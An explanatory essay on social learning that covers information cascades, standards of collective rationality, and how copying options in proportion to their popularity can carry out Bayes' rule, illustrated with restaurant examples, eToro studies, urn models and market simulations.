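# Copying popular choices: when it makes a group's beliefs rational

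## Learning from other people's choices, and what it means for a group to be rational

Social learning means using other people's choices, or the results of those choices, to make one's own. For example, a tourist might choose the fuller of two restaurants, or a small investor might copy a trader whom thousands of others already copy. Economists began to model social learning closely in the early 1990s, and psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists now study it too. Much of this research is about whether people who rely on popularity end up, as a group, choosing what their combined evidence supports.

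A Szechuan restaurant chain in Beijing had about 60 hot dishes on its menu, and customers found it hard to choose. In October 2006, Cai, Chen and Fang (2007, *Observational Learning*) put plaques on some of its tables. At five sites, the plaque listed the five dishes that had sold best there the week before. At four other sites, it listed five "sample dishes", which were the site's actual top three and two chosen at random, with no mention of rank. Every site also left some tables without plaques. The researchers used the sample dishes to check whether diners order a dish just because a plaque makes it easier to notice. In the journal version, Cai, Chen and Fang (2009) found that the ranking increased orders for the top five dishes by 13 to 20 percent, and they found no significant effect from mere mention. The diners were therefore probably treating last week's sales as information about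 quality.

They also seem to have relied on it more when they knew less. The effect was somewhat stronger among infrequent customers, though the evidence for this is modest. Fishman and Gneezy (2011), in *A Field Study of Social Learning*, found a similar pattern at two adjacent fast-food restaurants near a university. At the start of the academic year, when many customers were new, the relative length of the queues affected which restaurant they chose. By the middle of the year, when most had eaten there before, it had no significant effect.

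Copying popular choices is sensible for any one diner, but it causes a problem when everyone does it. The Beijing chain liked the rankings enough to keep displaying them after the experiment, and from then on each week's bestsellers depended partly on the previous week's ranking. A dish could stay on the list because it was good or because being listed led more people to order it.

### Options, signals and Bayes' rule

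An option is anything a person might choose, such as a dish, a restaurant or a trader to copy. Its popularity is the number or share of people who chose it in the previous period. A signal is noisy evidence about how good an option is, private if only one person sees it and public if anyone can. Most of the theory assumes that people want roughly the same thing, so that one option is better for all of them. Diners, for example, differ in taste but all care whether the kitchen is competent. Krafft, Shmueli and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Bayesian collective learning emerges from heuristic social learning* that popularity is a poorer guide where tastes differ widely.

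Suppose there are two restaurants, A and B, and one of them is better. The probability that a person gives to "A is better" before seeing a new signal is the prior. The probability afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(A | signal) = P(signal | A) × P(A) / [P(signal | A) × P(A) + P(signal | B) × P(B)]

Here P(A) is the prior, and P(signal | A) is the chance of getting that signal if A is the better place. If signals are right 70 percent of the time and the prior is one half, one signal in favour of A gives a posterior of 0.7 × 0.5 / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5), which is 0.70. That posterior is the prior for the next signal. If the next signal also favours A, the result is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. If it favours B, the two signals cancel and the person's belief in A returns to one half.

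Only the difference between the two counts therefore matters, a property that Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) build into the simplest model of their survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*. Six signals for A and four for B are worth as much as two for A and none for B. Weak signals also add up fast, so a crowd of poorly informed people can together hold nearly conclusive evidence. If 100 people hold one signal each and 70 of the signals favour A, the surplus is 40, each surplus signal multiplies the odds by 7/3, and the odds on A come to about 500 trillion to one.

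### What people can see of one another

That answer would be easy to reach if everyone could share everything they had seen, but they can't, and what they see instead varies. Three situations recur in the literature, and results from one often don't hold in another.

In the barest case, people see only past choices. This was nearly true of the Beijing diners, since the plaque showed them what had sold but not how it had tasted. A choice is a crude summary of the evidence behind it, because someone who is 51 percent sure of A and someone who is 99 percent sure both choose A. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare a line of people who can see all earlier signals with a line who can see only earlier choices. People far enough back in the first line almost surely choose correctly. In the second, at least in the simplest model, the accuracy of what anyone can infer from the line reaches a limit and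 stops improving.

Often, though, people see both choices and their results. Doctors learn which treatments their colleagues gave and how the patients fared. Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011), in *The Independence Thesis*, model a scientific community this way, with each researcher observing their neighbours' experiments and outcomes. Results are much more informative than choices alone, but they exist only for options that somebody has tried, and whoever tries an option bears any loss. In an example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, action *a* yields either 1 or −1, action *b* yields either 2 or −2, and everyone learns what an action yields as soon as anyone takes it. If *a* turns out to yield 1, a person who chooses only once will switch to *b* only if more than 75 percent sure that it yields 2, because at exactly 75 percent its expected payoff is 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1. If everyone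 is only 70 percent sure, they all stay with *a*, even though a single trial of *b* would show everyone what it yields.

The remaining situation combines popularity with a new public signal. On eToro, an online platform whose users can automatically copy one another's trades, anyone can look up how many followers a trader has and how well that trader has been doing. Krafft and colleagues model how users choose whom to follow from these two pieces of information, with popularity standing in for past evidence and the latest result adding new evidence. Traders build a track record even if they have no followers, so nobody has to copy a trader to find out how good that trader is. Because the track record is public, the evidence stays visible whatever users choose. Their attention is limited, however, since no user could read every profile. The main positive result about copying depends on these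 favourable conditions.

### Three standards for a group

In *Overcoming Individual Limitations Through Distributed Computation*, Hardy, Krafft and colleagues (2022) propose a formal test of whether a group is rational. A population is rational if the probability that any one member makes a given choice equals the posterior probability that the choice is best, given everything the population has observed. In a large group, the first probability is roughly the share of members who make that choice. If all the evidence together gives restaurant A a 0.7 probability of being better than restaurant B, then 70 in 100 diners should be at A and 30 at B. From here on, "collective rationality" has this meaning.

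This standard of rationality looks odd because a group that meets it can do worse than one that doesn't. Suppose people know that A is the better restaurant with probability 0.7. Each of them should then go to A. If a meal at the better restaurant counts as 1 and a meal at the worse one as 0, a group whose members all go to A can expect an average of 0.70 per person. A group that splits 70 to 30 can expect only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

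The best answer, I think it fair to say on the literature's behalf, lies in what the split does for the next people to arrive. — 

Someone who sees a 70 to 30 split can tell how strong the evidence is, use the share as a prior, and update it when a new signal comes in. Someone who sees 100 people at A learns which restaurant was ahead but not by how much, and the share gives them a prior of 1, which no new signal can change under Bayes' rule. Probability matching means choosing each option with the probability that it is best. *Human collective intelligence as distributed Bayesian inference* (Krafft, Zheng and colleagues, 2016) also defends it from the individual's side, as reasonable for people with limited time and computing power. Neither argument removes matching's loss of 0.12 per head. Matching measures how well a group keeps its evidence, and a group can do that well while its members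 eat worse than they could.

An older standard requires only that the group eventually settle on the right option. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this asymptotic learning, which means that as more people choose in turn, an outsider who saw their choices could get ever closer to certainty about the truth. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues use a similar standard, that the probability of choosing a best option approaches one. They insist on applying it to actions, because a scientist who cycled through every available theory forever would learn which was best but keep working with the bad ones just as often.

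The last standard is regret, the average reward a group loses by not always choosing the best option. If the best restaurant serves a good meal 60 percent of the time, and the restaurants people pick do so 50 percent of the time on average, regret is 0.10.

A group can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose that restaurant A serves a good meal 60 percent of the time and B 58 percent. A town that settles on B permanently never finds the better restaurant, but its average regret is only 0.02 per evening. Another town spends its first thousand evenings at a place where only one meal in ten is good, then moves to A and stays. It passes the test of eventual success, but its regret averages 0.50 per evening over those thousand evenings. A town that matches its posterior will also settle on the better restaurant if informative signals keep arriving, because the posterior approaches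 certainty. If the signals stop when the posterior is 0.7, the town is still collectively rational, but it stays split 70 to 30.

Eventual success is the least reassuring of the three in practice. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe models in which a group is certain to get things right eventually, but the expected time until it does is infinite. An observer with finite data might not be able to tell such a group from one that had stopped learning.

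### Why good reasoning does not add up

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51 percent chance that A is better. Each person also has a private signal of equal quality, and 99 of the 100 signals favour B. The one person whose signal favours A happens to choose first, and goes to A. The second person can infer that signal from the choice. It cancels their own signal for B, leaving the initial 51 percent, so they also go to A.

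But the second person would have gone to A with either signal, so the third learns nothing from that choice and faces the same problem. Everyone ends up at A, though the signals taken together make it practically certain that B is better. Economists call this an informational cascade, in which people choose the same way whatever their private signals.

Nobody in the story makes a mistake. If the second person had followed their private signal and gone to B, their chance of the better dinner would have fallen from 51 percent to 49. The third person would then have counted two signals for B against one for A and gone to B, and everyone behind would have followed. The second person's small loss would have led 98 other people to the right restaurant, but a diner who cares only about their own dinner has no reason to accept it. Banerjee calls the harm a herd externality because it falls on people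 other than the one who decides.

Seeing results as well as choices does not remove the problem. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues prove that a learning method can be sure to succeed for a lone researcher yet fail when a whole community uses it. In their example, a researcher mostly works on whichever theory has done best so far, but occasionally picks one at random. These random picks become rarer over time, and rarer still for someone who sees more of other people's evidence. Suppose the chance of a random pick at stage *n* is 1/*n* for a researcher working alone and 1/*n*³ for one who also sees the work of two colleagues. The sum of 1/*n* grows without limit, so the lone researcher never stops trying neglected theories. The sum of 1/*n*³ is about 1.2, so each member of the group of three can expect to make only about that many random picks, however long they work. If the best theory does badly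 at first by chance, all three may abandon it for good.

The reverse also happens. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues consider researchers who each return to a favourite theory with probability 1/*n* at stage *n* and otherwise follow whatever has worked best. Alone, they can easily get stuck, because they only try their favourite and the current leader. But in a connected network where every theory is someone's favourite, the community is sure to converge on a best theory. The researcher who favours the best theory keeps testing it, the neighbours see the results and adopt it, and then their own neighbours do the same.

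Overconfidence can help in a similar way when people see only choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that if the first ten people in a line greatly overrate their own signals, each acts on that signal alone, so everyone further back can infer ten signals instead of perhaps two. This helps only if some people are not overconfident, because if everyone were, their choices would reveal all the signals but nobody would use anyone else's.

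In these cases a minority's poor judgement supplies what the majority lacks. Hardy and colleagues describe a more surprising group, in which every member follows the same crude rule, known as social sampling. Each person looks up the choice of one randomly chosen member of the previous generation, accepts or rejects it based on a few new observations, and tries another person if they reject it. Nobody sees the group's accumulated evidence, but in a large enough population the share of people making each choice still matches the posterior.

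## How copying in proportion to popularity carries out Bayes' rule

Suppose a newcomer to a town asks one randomly chosen resident where they ate last night. If 54 percent of residents ate at restaurant A, the answer will be A with probability 0.54. This is the first step of social sampling: the newcomer samples a restaurant with probability proportional to its popularity, without needing a list of restaurants or a count of diners. Someone using a ranked list, like the one on eToro, could also take this step if their chance of stopping at a name were proportional to its number of followers.

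In the second step, each person decides whether to accept the option they drew, based on its latest signal. Krafft and colleagues, who proposed the rule in 2016, simplify this signal to either good or bad. A person accepts the option with probability η (eta) if its signal is good and 1 − η if it is bad, where η is the chance that the best option gives a good signal in any one period and is above one half. If η is 0.7, people accept an option with a good signal 70 percent of the time and an option with a bad signal 30 percent of the time. Anyone who rejects an option returns to the first step and draws again, possibly getting the same one, until they accept something.

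The chance of accepting on any one try is at least 1 − η, so the average number of tries is at most 1/(1 − η), as Krafft and colleagues noted in 2021. If η is 0.7, the average is at most about 3.3 tries, however many restaurants the town has.

### Why the shares equal the posterior

Take three restaurants, A, B and C. Let s(A) be the share of people who chose A in the previous period, and a(A) the probability of accepting A given its latest signal. The chance of drawing A and accepting it on a single try is s(A) × a(A). A failed try only delays the choice, because the next one starts afresh with the same chances. The probability of ending up at A is therefore the chance of drawing and accepting A on one try, divided by the chance of drawing and accepting anything:

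P(choose A) = s(A) × a(A) / [s(A) × a(A) + s(B) × a(B) + s(C) × a(C)]

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with popularity in place of the prior and the acceptance probability in place of the chance of getting the signal. It is Bayes' rule only if the acceptance probabilities are right, and the right values depend on what the options are like. Krafft and colleagues assume that exactly one option is best and gives good signals with probability η, while every other option gives good and bad signals equally often. Computer scientists call this a hide-and-seek problem.

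If A is the best restaurant, the probability of tonight's three signals is a(A) for A's signal, times one half for B's and one half for C's. If B is the best, it is a(B) for B's signal, times one half for A's and one half for C's. The halves cancel whichever restaurant is best, leaving only the acceptance probabilities. A diner can therefore judge a restaurant on its own latest signal without looking up the others.

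If last night's shares equalled the posterior given all the signals up to then, each person tonight chooses A with a probability equal to the new posterior. In a very large group, the share of people who choose A is almost exactly that probability, so tonight's shares can serve as tomorrow's prior. If the starting shares match the correct prior, the shares therefore closely match the posterior every night afterwards.

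Suppose the three restaurants begin equally popular and η is 0.7. On the first night, the signal is good for A and bad for B and C. Multiplying each restaurant's share by its acceptance probability gives 0.233 for A and 0.100 each for B and C. Dividing these by their total, 0.433, gives the new shares. On the second night, the signal is good for A and B and bad for C.

| Restaurant | Starting share | First signal | Share after it | Second signal | Share after it | Posterior from the full record |
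|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | good | 0.538 | good | 0.620 | 0.49 / 0.79 = 0.620 |
| B | 0.333 | bad | 0.231 | good | 0.266 | 0.21 / 0.79 = 0.266 |
| C | 0.333 | bad | 0.231 | bad | 0.114 | 0.09 / 0.79 = 0.114 |

The last column shows what a single careful reasoner would get from both nights' signals. A had two good nights (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), B had one good and one bad (0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21), and C had two bad (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). The group's result matches the reasoner's, although nobody in the group did this calculation and nobody on the second night needed to know what happened on the first.

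The shares depend only on the ratio between the two acceptance probabilities. If people always accepted a good signal and accepted a bad one three times in seven, the shares would be the same, but people would need fewer tries. Krafft and colleagues use this to extend the rule to signals with more than two values. People then accept an option with a probability proportional to the likelihood ratio of its signal, which is the chance of seeing that signal from the best option divided by the chance of seeing it from an ordinary one. This works only if the likelihood ratio has an upper limit, because an acceptance probability cannot exceed 1.

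### Popularity as a prior

Some of these researchers had used popularity as a prior before they proposed the two-step rule. In *Popularity and Performance*, Krafft, Zheng and colleagues (2014) modelled people who each decide, in every period, whether to take a single action. Everyone sees one new signal of the action's quality and the number of people who took it last period. They then take it with a probability equal to the posterior that it is good. Because everyone did the same last period, the share who took the action then approximates the previous posterior, so each person can use that share as a prior and only has to update it with the new signal. The model also adds a small constant to the count so that an action nobody took can still become popular.

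The model implies that good news should win more new followers for an option that is already popular. Krafft and colleagues end with the remark that "perhaps the rich get richer for good reason." But under Bayes' rule, the gain grows with popularity only up to about the halfway mark and then shrinks, because a group that is nearly certain can't become much more certain. Suppose a good action gives good signals 70 percent of the time and a bad one 50 percent. One good signal should then raise a share of 10 percent to 13.5 percent, a share of 50 percent to 58.3 percent, and a share of 90 percent to 92.6 percent. On a platform with thousands of traders, where most shares are tiny, popularity would nearly always amplify good news.

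In the 2014 model, each person still does the Bayesian arithmetic, which means adding up a term for every option, however many there are. The two-step rule replaces this sum with repeated tries.

The people who went to A on the second night had all seen the same signals, so counting each of them as separate evidence would greatly exaggerate the case for A. Social sampling avoids this by using last night's share only once, as a prior that already sums up the earlier signals, and adding tonight's signal once, through the acceptance step. An earlier model, *A Model of Decision-Making in Groups of Humans* (2012), also combines Bayesian estimation with probability matching, but it has each individual treat other people's guesses as independent of one another, an assumption that social sampling does not need.

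The two sources, popularity and the latest signal, must not overlap, however. Suppose that on the second night a diner looks at the previous night's shares and then, to be thorough, checks each restaurant's full record instead of its latest signal. The first night's signals now count twice, and the diner's probability for A comes out at 0.79 when it should be 0.62. Someone who has the full record should ignore popularity. Latecomers make the same mistake if they copy people who have already chosen that evening and then apply that evening's signal themselves. On the first night, this would put 73 percent of them at A instead of 54 percent.

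Hardly anyone chooses afresh every night, and Krafft and colleagues show that the rule also works if people keep their earlier choices until the evidence turns against them. Suppose 300 diners start with 100 at each restaurant, and each stays with probability η after a good signal and 1 − η after a bad one. After the first night, 70 stay at A, 30 at B and 30 at C. The other 170 choose again by social sampling from the original shares, and about 92 of them go to A and 39 to each of the others. The totals are roughly 162, 69 and 69, which match the shares in the table because the people who stay and the people who choose again are both split 7 to 3 to 3. This version is also less demanding, since a regular customer only has to notice how the latest dinner went and needs to ask other people only after deciding to leave.

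### What the result depends on

The group has to be very large because the formula gives probabilities, and the actual shares are reliably close to them only in a large group. After the second night each diner has a 0.114 chance of choosing C, so in a group of ten there is about a 30 percent chance that nobody does. Nobody can then recommend C to the next night's diners, so the group loses it for good, even if it was the best restaurant. Krafft and colleagues therefore assume many more people than options, and when they apply the model they add a small constant to each option's popularity so that none falls to zero. Hardy and colleagues argue that smaller groups still follow Bayes' rule on average, but any one of them can stray far from it.

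The hide-and-seek assumption, that one option is best and all the others are equal, is probably the least realistic. Suppose there are only two restaurants, one good on 70 percent of nights and the other on 65 percent. If A has had three more good nights than B, the probability that A is the better one is only about 0.66, because the two are so similar. But people who use the rule with η at 0.7 would put 93 percent of the group at A, because they treat each good night as evidence that A is much better than the alternative.

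The shares come out right only if people also know η. If they assume 0.9 when the truth is 0.7, 82 percent of them choose A after the first night's signals, instead of 54 percent. In simulations by Krafft and colleagues, however, the value of η that agents assumed hardly affected their rewards in the final round, as long as they gave some weight to performance. The simulated groups had 1,000 to 10,000 agents choosing among 5 to 100 options. A group can therefore hold beliefs that are badly exaggerated by the Bayesian standard and still earn about as much.

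Tastes matter because popularity combines the choices of people who want different things. If 80 percent of a town like mild food and go to A, and 20 percent like spicy food and go to B, a newcomer who likes spicy food will start with a prior of 0.8 on the wrong restaurant. More evidence will not correct this, because each group is already right about what suits it. In the online experiment reported in *Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences* (2024), participants' choices depended on their own measured preferences as well as on what others chose, and their prior beliefs leaned towards what they preferred. Krafft (2017), in *A Rational Choice Framework for Collective Behavior*, points to people's tendency to associate with others like themselves as a partial remedy. A newcomer who likes spicy food learns more from the choices of friends who like it too. Differences in expertise raise a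 similar problem, because a popularity count gives a novice's choice the same weight as an expert's.

One condition is that each period's signal must be independent of earlier signals, given how good the option is. If a restaurant's review on Tuesday is Monday's review still on display, people who apply the rule on both days count it twice. In their 2016 analysis of eToro, Krafft and colleagues measured performance by a 30-day rolling average, so consecutive days' figures shared almost all their data. In 2021 they used a single day's trades, which avoids that overlap, though they acknowledge that they ignored other correlations over time and changes in traders' skill.

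Everyone who considers an option in a given period must also see the same signal. Suppose instead that each diner at a restaurant has a good or bad meal independently of everyone else. A very large group would then have enough evidence on the first night to identify the best restaurant with near certainty. But if restaurant A is the best, social sampling would only raise its share from 33 to 37 percent, because each person reacts to one meal and the good and bad experiences largely offset each other. The shares would keep moving in the right direction, but they would lag far behind what the group's evidence supports.

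Signals must also arrive for every option, whether or not anyone chooses it. This doesn't happen in the model in *Information Sampling, Belief Synchronization, and Collective Illusions*, where people learn only from the options they try and are more likely to try popular ones. If most of them come by chance to dislike an option, they are unlikely to try it again, so their opinion of it stays low. In the hide-and-seek model, an unpopular option keeps producing signals, and a run of good ones will bring people back.

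Even with perfect signals, the diners' shares match rational beliefs only if they did at the start. Krafft and colleagues start from a uniform prior, which here means equal shares. Suppose instead that C opened a year before the others and begins with 80 percent of the diners, while A and B have 10 percent each. After the two nights in the table, C would still lead with 51 percent, against 35 percent for A and 15 percent for B. The group would have applied Bayes' rule correctly, but to a prior that nobody had reason to hold. C's undeserved advantage over A, a factor of eight in the odds, never disappears, but three more good signals for A than for C would be enough to outweigh it. An option that starts with no customers can never gain any unless some people try things that nobody has recommended.

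Finally, everyone has to follow the rule. Suppose half the diners ignore popularity on the second night and go only by the latest signal. A and B both had good signals, so these diners split evenly between them, except for the few who go to C. A's overall share is then 0.52 instead of 0.62. The shares no longer reflect part of the first night's evidence, and the next night's diners cannot recover it from them. Each person therefore has less reason to trust popularity when others don't follow the rule.

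### The temptation to pick the leader

Members of a group that follows social sampling are probability matching, so they do worse than they would by choosing the option most likely to be best. After the second night, a diner who goes to A picks the best restaurant with probability 0.62, while one who follows the rule does so with probability 0.62² + 0.27² + 0.11², or about 0.47. The difference in good dinners is smaller, about 62 in 100 for going to A and 59 for matching, because even an ordinary restaurant is good half the time. One person in a crowd of thousands could go to A and get the extra three without noticeably changing what anyone else can learn.

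Suppose everyone does this, so that all the diners are at A. On the third night the signal is bad for A and good for B and C. By Bayes' rule, A and B now each have probability 0.41, and C has the remaining 0.18. A group that had split 62, 27 and 11 would move to exactly those shares. A group entirely at A cannot move, because everyone its members ask will name A, and they will keep drawing A until they accept it. Hardy and colleagues note that, in general, evidence can fail to accumulate when people always choose the option that looks best instead of choosing probabilistically.

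The strength of the temptation depends on what people can see. Someone with a full popularity table can identify the leader, but someone who asks only one or two residents cannot. On the second night, a diner who copied a random person's previous choice without checking the latest signal would be right with probability 0.42. The full rule raises this to 0.47, so following it is no sacrifice for someone with this narrow view.

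Psychologists have long observed that people match probabilities in simple prediction tasks, even when nobody else benefits. Koehler and James (2009), in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, describe a typical case in which a green light comes on in 75 percent of trials and a red light in the rest. Many people predict green on about 75 percent of trials, although they would be right more often if they always predicted green. Economists are less sure how to interpret this, and Vulkan (2000), in *An Economist's Perspective on Probability Matching*, reports conflicting views about what "probability matching" means and whether the data are valid. One source of confusion is that a person who varies their guesses over many trials is doing something different from a crowd whose members each choose once. Social sampling needs only the crowd's choices to match the probabilities.

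People also seem to match less when the stakes are high. Hardy and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people matched less when they had large financial incentives or consistent feedback, and they expect less social sampling under those conditions. This is a serious limitation, because a group presumably most wants to keep a good record of its evidence when much depends on the choice.

Krafft's 2017 thesis includes an evolutionary simulation that starts with 1 percent social samplers and 99 percent agents who ignore other people's choices. The social samplers gradually take over. This shows the advantage of learning from others, but the simulation has no agents who pick the most popular option, so it leaves open whether matching would last among people who could exploit it. Krafft and colleagues also defend matching on the grounds that it resembles Thompson sampling, an efficient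 method of exploring uncertain options.

### A group belief, or a pattern of choices

Krafft and colleagues conclude from the match between shares and posterior that groups can be interpreted as "irreducible, cognitively coherent, distributed information processing systems." Krafft explains the idea in the thesis with a line at a deli. The line as a whole ensures that customers are served in order of arrival, although each customer only has to stand behind the person in front. The line can reasonably be said to carry out a procedure that no individual carries out, but few people would say that it has beliefs about who is next.

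When the shares of a group choosing each hypothesis match the posterior probabilities, the match is weak evidence about how individual members reason. Eberhardt and Danks, in *Confirmation in the Cognitive Sciences*, criticise psychologists who use such matches to argue that individuals reason by Bayes' rule. Suppose three hypotheses have posterior probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If every participant reasons correctly from the same evidence and chooses the likeliest answer, they should all choose the third. Researchers usually find a split of roughly 30, 30 and 40 percent instead, and count it as confirmation. Eberhardt and Danks point out that the population then looks like a rational Bayesian learner, but its members do not.

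This conclusion is consistent with social sampling, which doesn't require the members to be fully Bayesian. But their criticism also applies to inferring a group belief from a pattern of choices. A town might split 62, 27 and 11 because its residents follow the rule, or because they belong to three camps, each certain of its own restaurant. The shares on a single night would be the same in both cases. Krafft and colleagues acknowledge that all their evidence from eToro is aggregate.

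These two towns would respond differently to the next signal, the bad night at A. The social samplers would move to 41, 41 and 18 percent, as Bayes' rule requires, while the three camps would stay where they were. It therefore makes some sense to call the social samplers' shares a group belief, since they respond to new evidence as a belief should and guide later choices.

However, popularity does not guide action as a rational agent's belief would. Krafft's thesis counts a group as a rational agent when its members together take the actions with the highest expected reward, given everything they have all observed. In the restaurant example, an agent who was 62 percent sure of A and had a thousand diners to place would send all of them to A. Spreading them out would bring in no extra information, because signals arrive about every restaurant wherever people eat. The agent could do this because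 it would store the 62 percent separately. Social samplers have no separate record, so their choices of where to eat also have to store the group's belief.

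## Why the weight on popularity must be linear

In social sampling, people are twice as likely to consider a restaurant that has twice as many diners. They might favour popular options more or less strongly than that, and the popularity exponent, γ (gamma), measures how strongly. People draw each option with probability proportional to its popularity raised to the power γ, then accept or reject it as before. If restaurant A has 80 percent of the diners and restaurant B has 20 percent, people draw A 80 percent of the time when γ is 1, 94 percent when γ is 2, and 67 percent when γ is one half.

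### What an exponent does to old evidence

The effect is easiest to see in the odds between two restaurants. Tonight's ratio of A's share to B's is last night's ratio raised to the power γ, times the ratio of their acceptance probabilities. Any other restaurants drop out, because every option's probability has the same denominator. In natural logarithms this becomes

L(t + 1) = γL(t) + e(t)

Here L(t) is the log of the ratio of A's share to B's at the start of night t, and e(t) is the evidence from that night's signals. If η is 0.7, e(t) is the log of 7/3, or about 0.85, when the signal is good for A and bad for B. It is about −0.85 in the opposite case and zero when the two signals agree.

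Each night, the exponent multiplies everything the group knew already. If the restaurants start out equally popular, repeating the step gives

L(t + 1) = e(t) + γe(t − 1) + γ²e(t − 2) + …

A signal that is k nights old therefore has weight γ^k. Under Bayes' rule, the log posterior odds are the log prior odds plus the evidence from each night, counted once, so the weights match Bayes' rule only when γ = 1.

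| γ | Weight of a signal 10 nights old | 50 nights old | 100 nights old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.64 | 2.7 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 117 | 13,800 |

With γ below 1, the group gradually forgets old evidence. At γ = 0.9, the weights add up to 10, so the group never holds more than ten nights' worth of evidence. Suppose A is good on 70 percent of nights and B on half of them, which favours A by about 0.17 a night on average. With γ = 1, A's lead keeps growing and its share approaches 100 percent. With γ = 0.9, the lead stays around 1.7, which corresponds to a share of about 84 percent, and it fluctuates enough that B has more diners on roughly one night in ten, no matter how many nights pass.

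With γ above 1, the earliest signals dominate. Suppose γ is 1.1, the restaurants begin equally popular, and the first eight nights all favour B, the worse one. B's lead is then 11.4 times the evidence from a single night. The exponent adds a tenth of the lead each night, which is more than one night's evidence can remove, so B's lead grows even if every later night favours A. This happens whenever the lead exceeds ten nights' evidence, and eight is the fewest opening nights that produce such a lead. With γ = 1, eight nights in A's favour would cancel the first eight.

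This follows from the large-group model, where a share can become tiny without reaching zero. After those eight nights the odds against A are about 16,000 to 1, so a group of 10,000 would more likely than not have nobody left at A.

Eight such nights in a row are very unlikely, but far fewer are usually enough. If the first two nights favour B, the town has about an even chance of staying with B permanently. Overall, a town with γ = 1.1 ends up permanently at the worse restaurant about 9 percent of the time.

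### Simulations of nearby exponents

Krafft and colleagues tested the exponent by simulation in 2016. Each group of agents faced one good option and a number of ordinary ones. Every option paid either 1 or 0 in each round, and choosing any of them cost 0.5. Ordinary options paid out with probability 0.5, so they earned nothing on average. The good option paid out with probability 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, so it earned an average of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. The groups had 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 agents, 5, 10 or 100 options, and 100, 500 or 1,000 rounds. The researchers ran all 81 combinations 500 times for each exponent they tried. The agents knew the true η, and a group's score was the average reward in the final round among agents who had chosen an option.

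Scores peaked when γ, the exponent on popularity, was 1, and fell sharply on either side. Krafft and colleagues write that linear weighting gave "dramatically better group outcomes" than even small deviations from it. Wrong values of η, by contrast, did little harm. An exponent of 1 also best fitted the choices of eToro's users.

The large-group model suggests why the fall is so steep when there are many options. Suppose there are 100 restaurants, and the best is good on 70 percent of nights while the others are good on 50 percent. With γ = 0.9, the best restaurant has an edge over each rival, but that edge stops growing, and with 99 rivals it gets only about 3 percent of the diners on a typical night. With γ = 1.1, one of the 99 is quite likely to get ahead early by luck, and the best restaurant ends up with most of the diners only about one time in four.

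The simulated agents differed from ideal social samplers in two ways. They considered one option per round and chose nothing if they rejected it, which lowers the number of choices but leaves the expected shares the same. Each option's weight also included the small smoothing constant mentioned earlier, 1 divided by the number of options, so lock-in was never strictly permanent.

The effect of the smoothing term depends on the exponent γ. Suppose 5,000 of 10,000 agents chose an option in the last round, and all of them chose the same one. The smoothing term then causes about two agents per round to draw an option when γ = 1, about 140 per round when γ = 0.5, and only one in about 2,500 rounds when γ = 2, which is longer than any of the simulations lasted. Simulations with γ far from 1 therefore change both the exponent and the effect of the smoothing term. Close to 1, that effect changes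 little, from about five agents per round at γ = 0.9 to about one at γ = 1.1, so the sharp fall there probably comes from the exponent itself.

### Urns, markets and conformists

Mathematicians have studied popularity exponents for decades using urn models. Each ball in the urn stands for a customer, and its colour stands for the product they chose. Each new customer adds a ball whose colour depends on the proportions already there. Unlike last night's diners, old customers stay in the count permanently.

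Hill, Lane and Sudderth (1980), in *A Strong Law for Some Generalized Urn Processes*, prove that the proportion of red balls always settles at a value where it equals the chance of adding a red ball. It never settles at such a value if a one-point rise in the proportion there raises the chance by more than one point, because small deviations grow. Under the power rule, the slope of the chance against the proportion is γ at an even split, so two equally good products can share a market evenly if γ is below 1 but not if it is above 1. The theorem assumes that both colours always have some chance of being added, which a smoothing term would ensure.

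In *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023) also allow products to differ in quality. They raise each product's popularity to a power and multiply the result by a constant for its attractiveness. If the power is above 1, one product eventually gets every new customer, and this can be any product. If the power is below 1, the shares settle at fixed values and the worse products keep some customers. If the power is exactly 1, the most attractive product's share approaches 100 percent.

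Economists know the case above 1 mainly from *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), in which small early accidents can leave an economy stuck with an inferior technology. This happens in Arthur's model because each technology improves as more people adopt it, whereas in social sampling popularity is evidence of quality but does not change it. Someone who follows the crowd in Arthur's model may therefore be choosing what is now the better product, and the group's mistake was to improve the wrong one.

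A model closer to social sampling is the "trial-offer" market in *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* (Maldonado, Van Hentenryck and colleagues, 2015). A customer tries a product with probability proportional to its visibility times the r-th power of its market share, then buys it with probability equal to its quality. This is social sampling, except that fixed quality replaces the latest signal and all past purchases replace last night's choices.

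The researchers prove that if r is below 1, the market always reaches the same shares, whatever happens early on. When songs are equally visible, each song's share is proportional to its quality raised to the power 1/(1 − r). If 80 percent of listeners download one song after hearing it and 72 percent download another, the better song ends up with 55 percent of downloads when r is 0.5, 60 percent when r is 0.75, and 74 percent when r is 0.9. When r is 1, the better song takes the whole market. When r is above 1, a single song usually takes the whole market, but early luck helps decide which one.

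The simulations by Maldonado and colleagues fit this pattern. They ran 40 markets with 50 songs and a million customers each, and displayed the best songs in the most visible places. Outcomes varied little between markets at r = 0.5, 0.75 and 1, but became hard to predict at 1.25. Yet r = 2 produced more downloads than r = 1 in runs of 100,000 customers, and fell slightly behind only in longer runs. A strong pull towards the most popular song can increase downloads for quite a while if that song is good, and in these markets the display helped the good songs from the start.

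Linear weighting doesn't guarantee success if something other than quality affects what people try. At r = 1, the product with the highest visibility times quality wins. In one of the simulated lists, the top position had a visibility of 0.80 and the fifth had 0.58. A song with quality 0.60 in the top position (0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48) would drive out a song with quality 0.80 in the fifth (0.58 × 0.80, or about 0.46).

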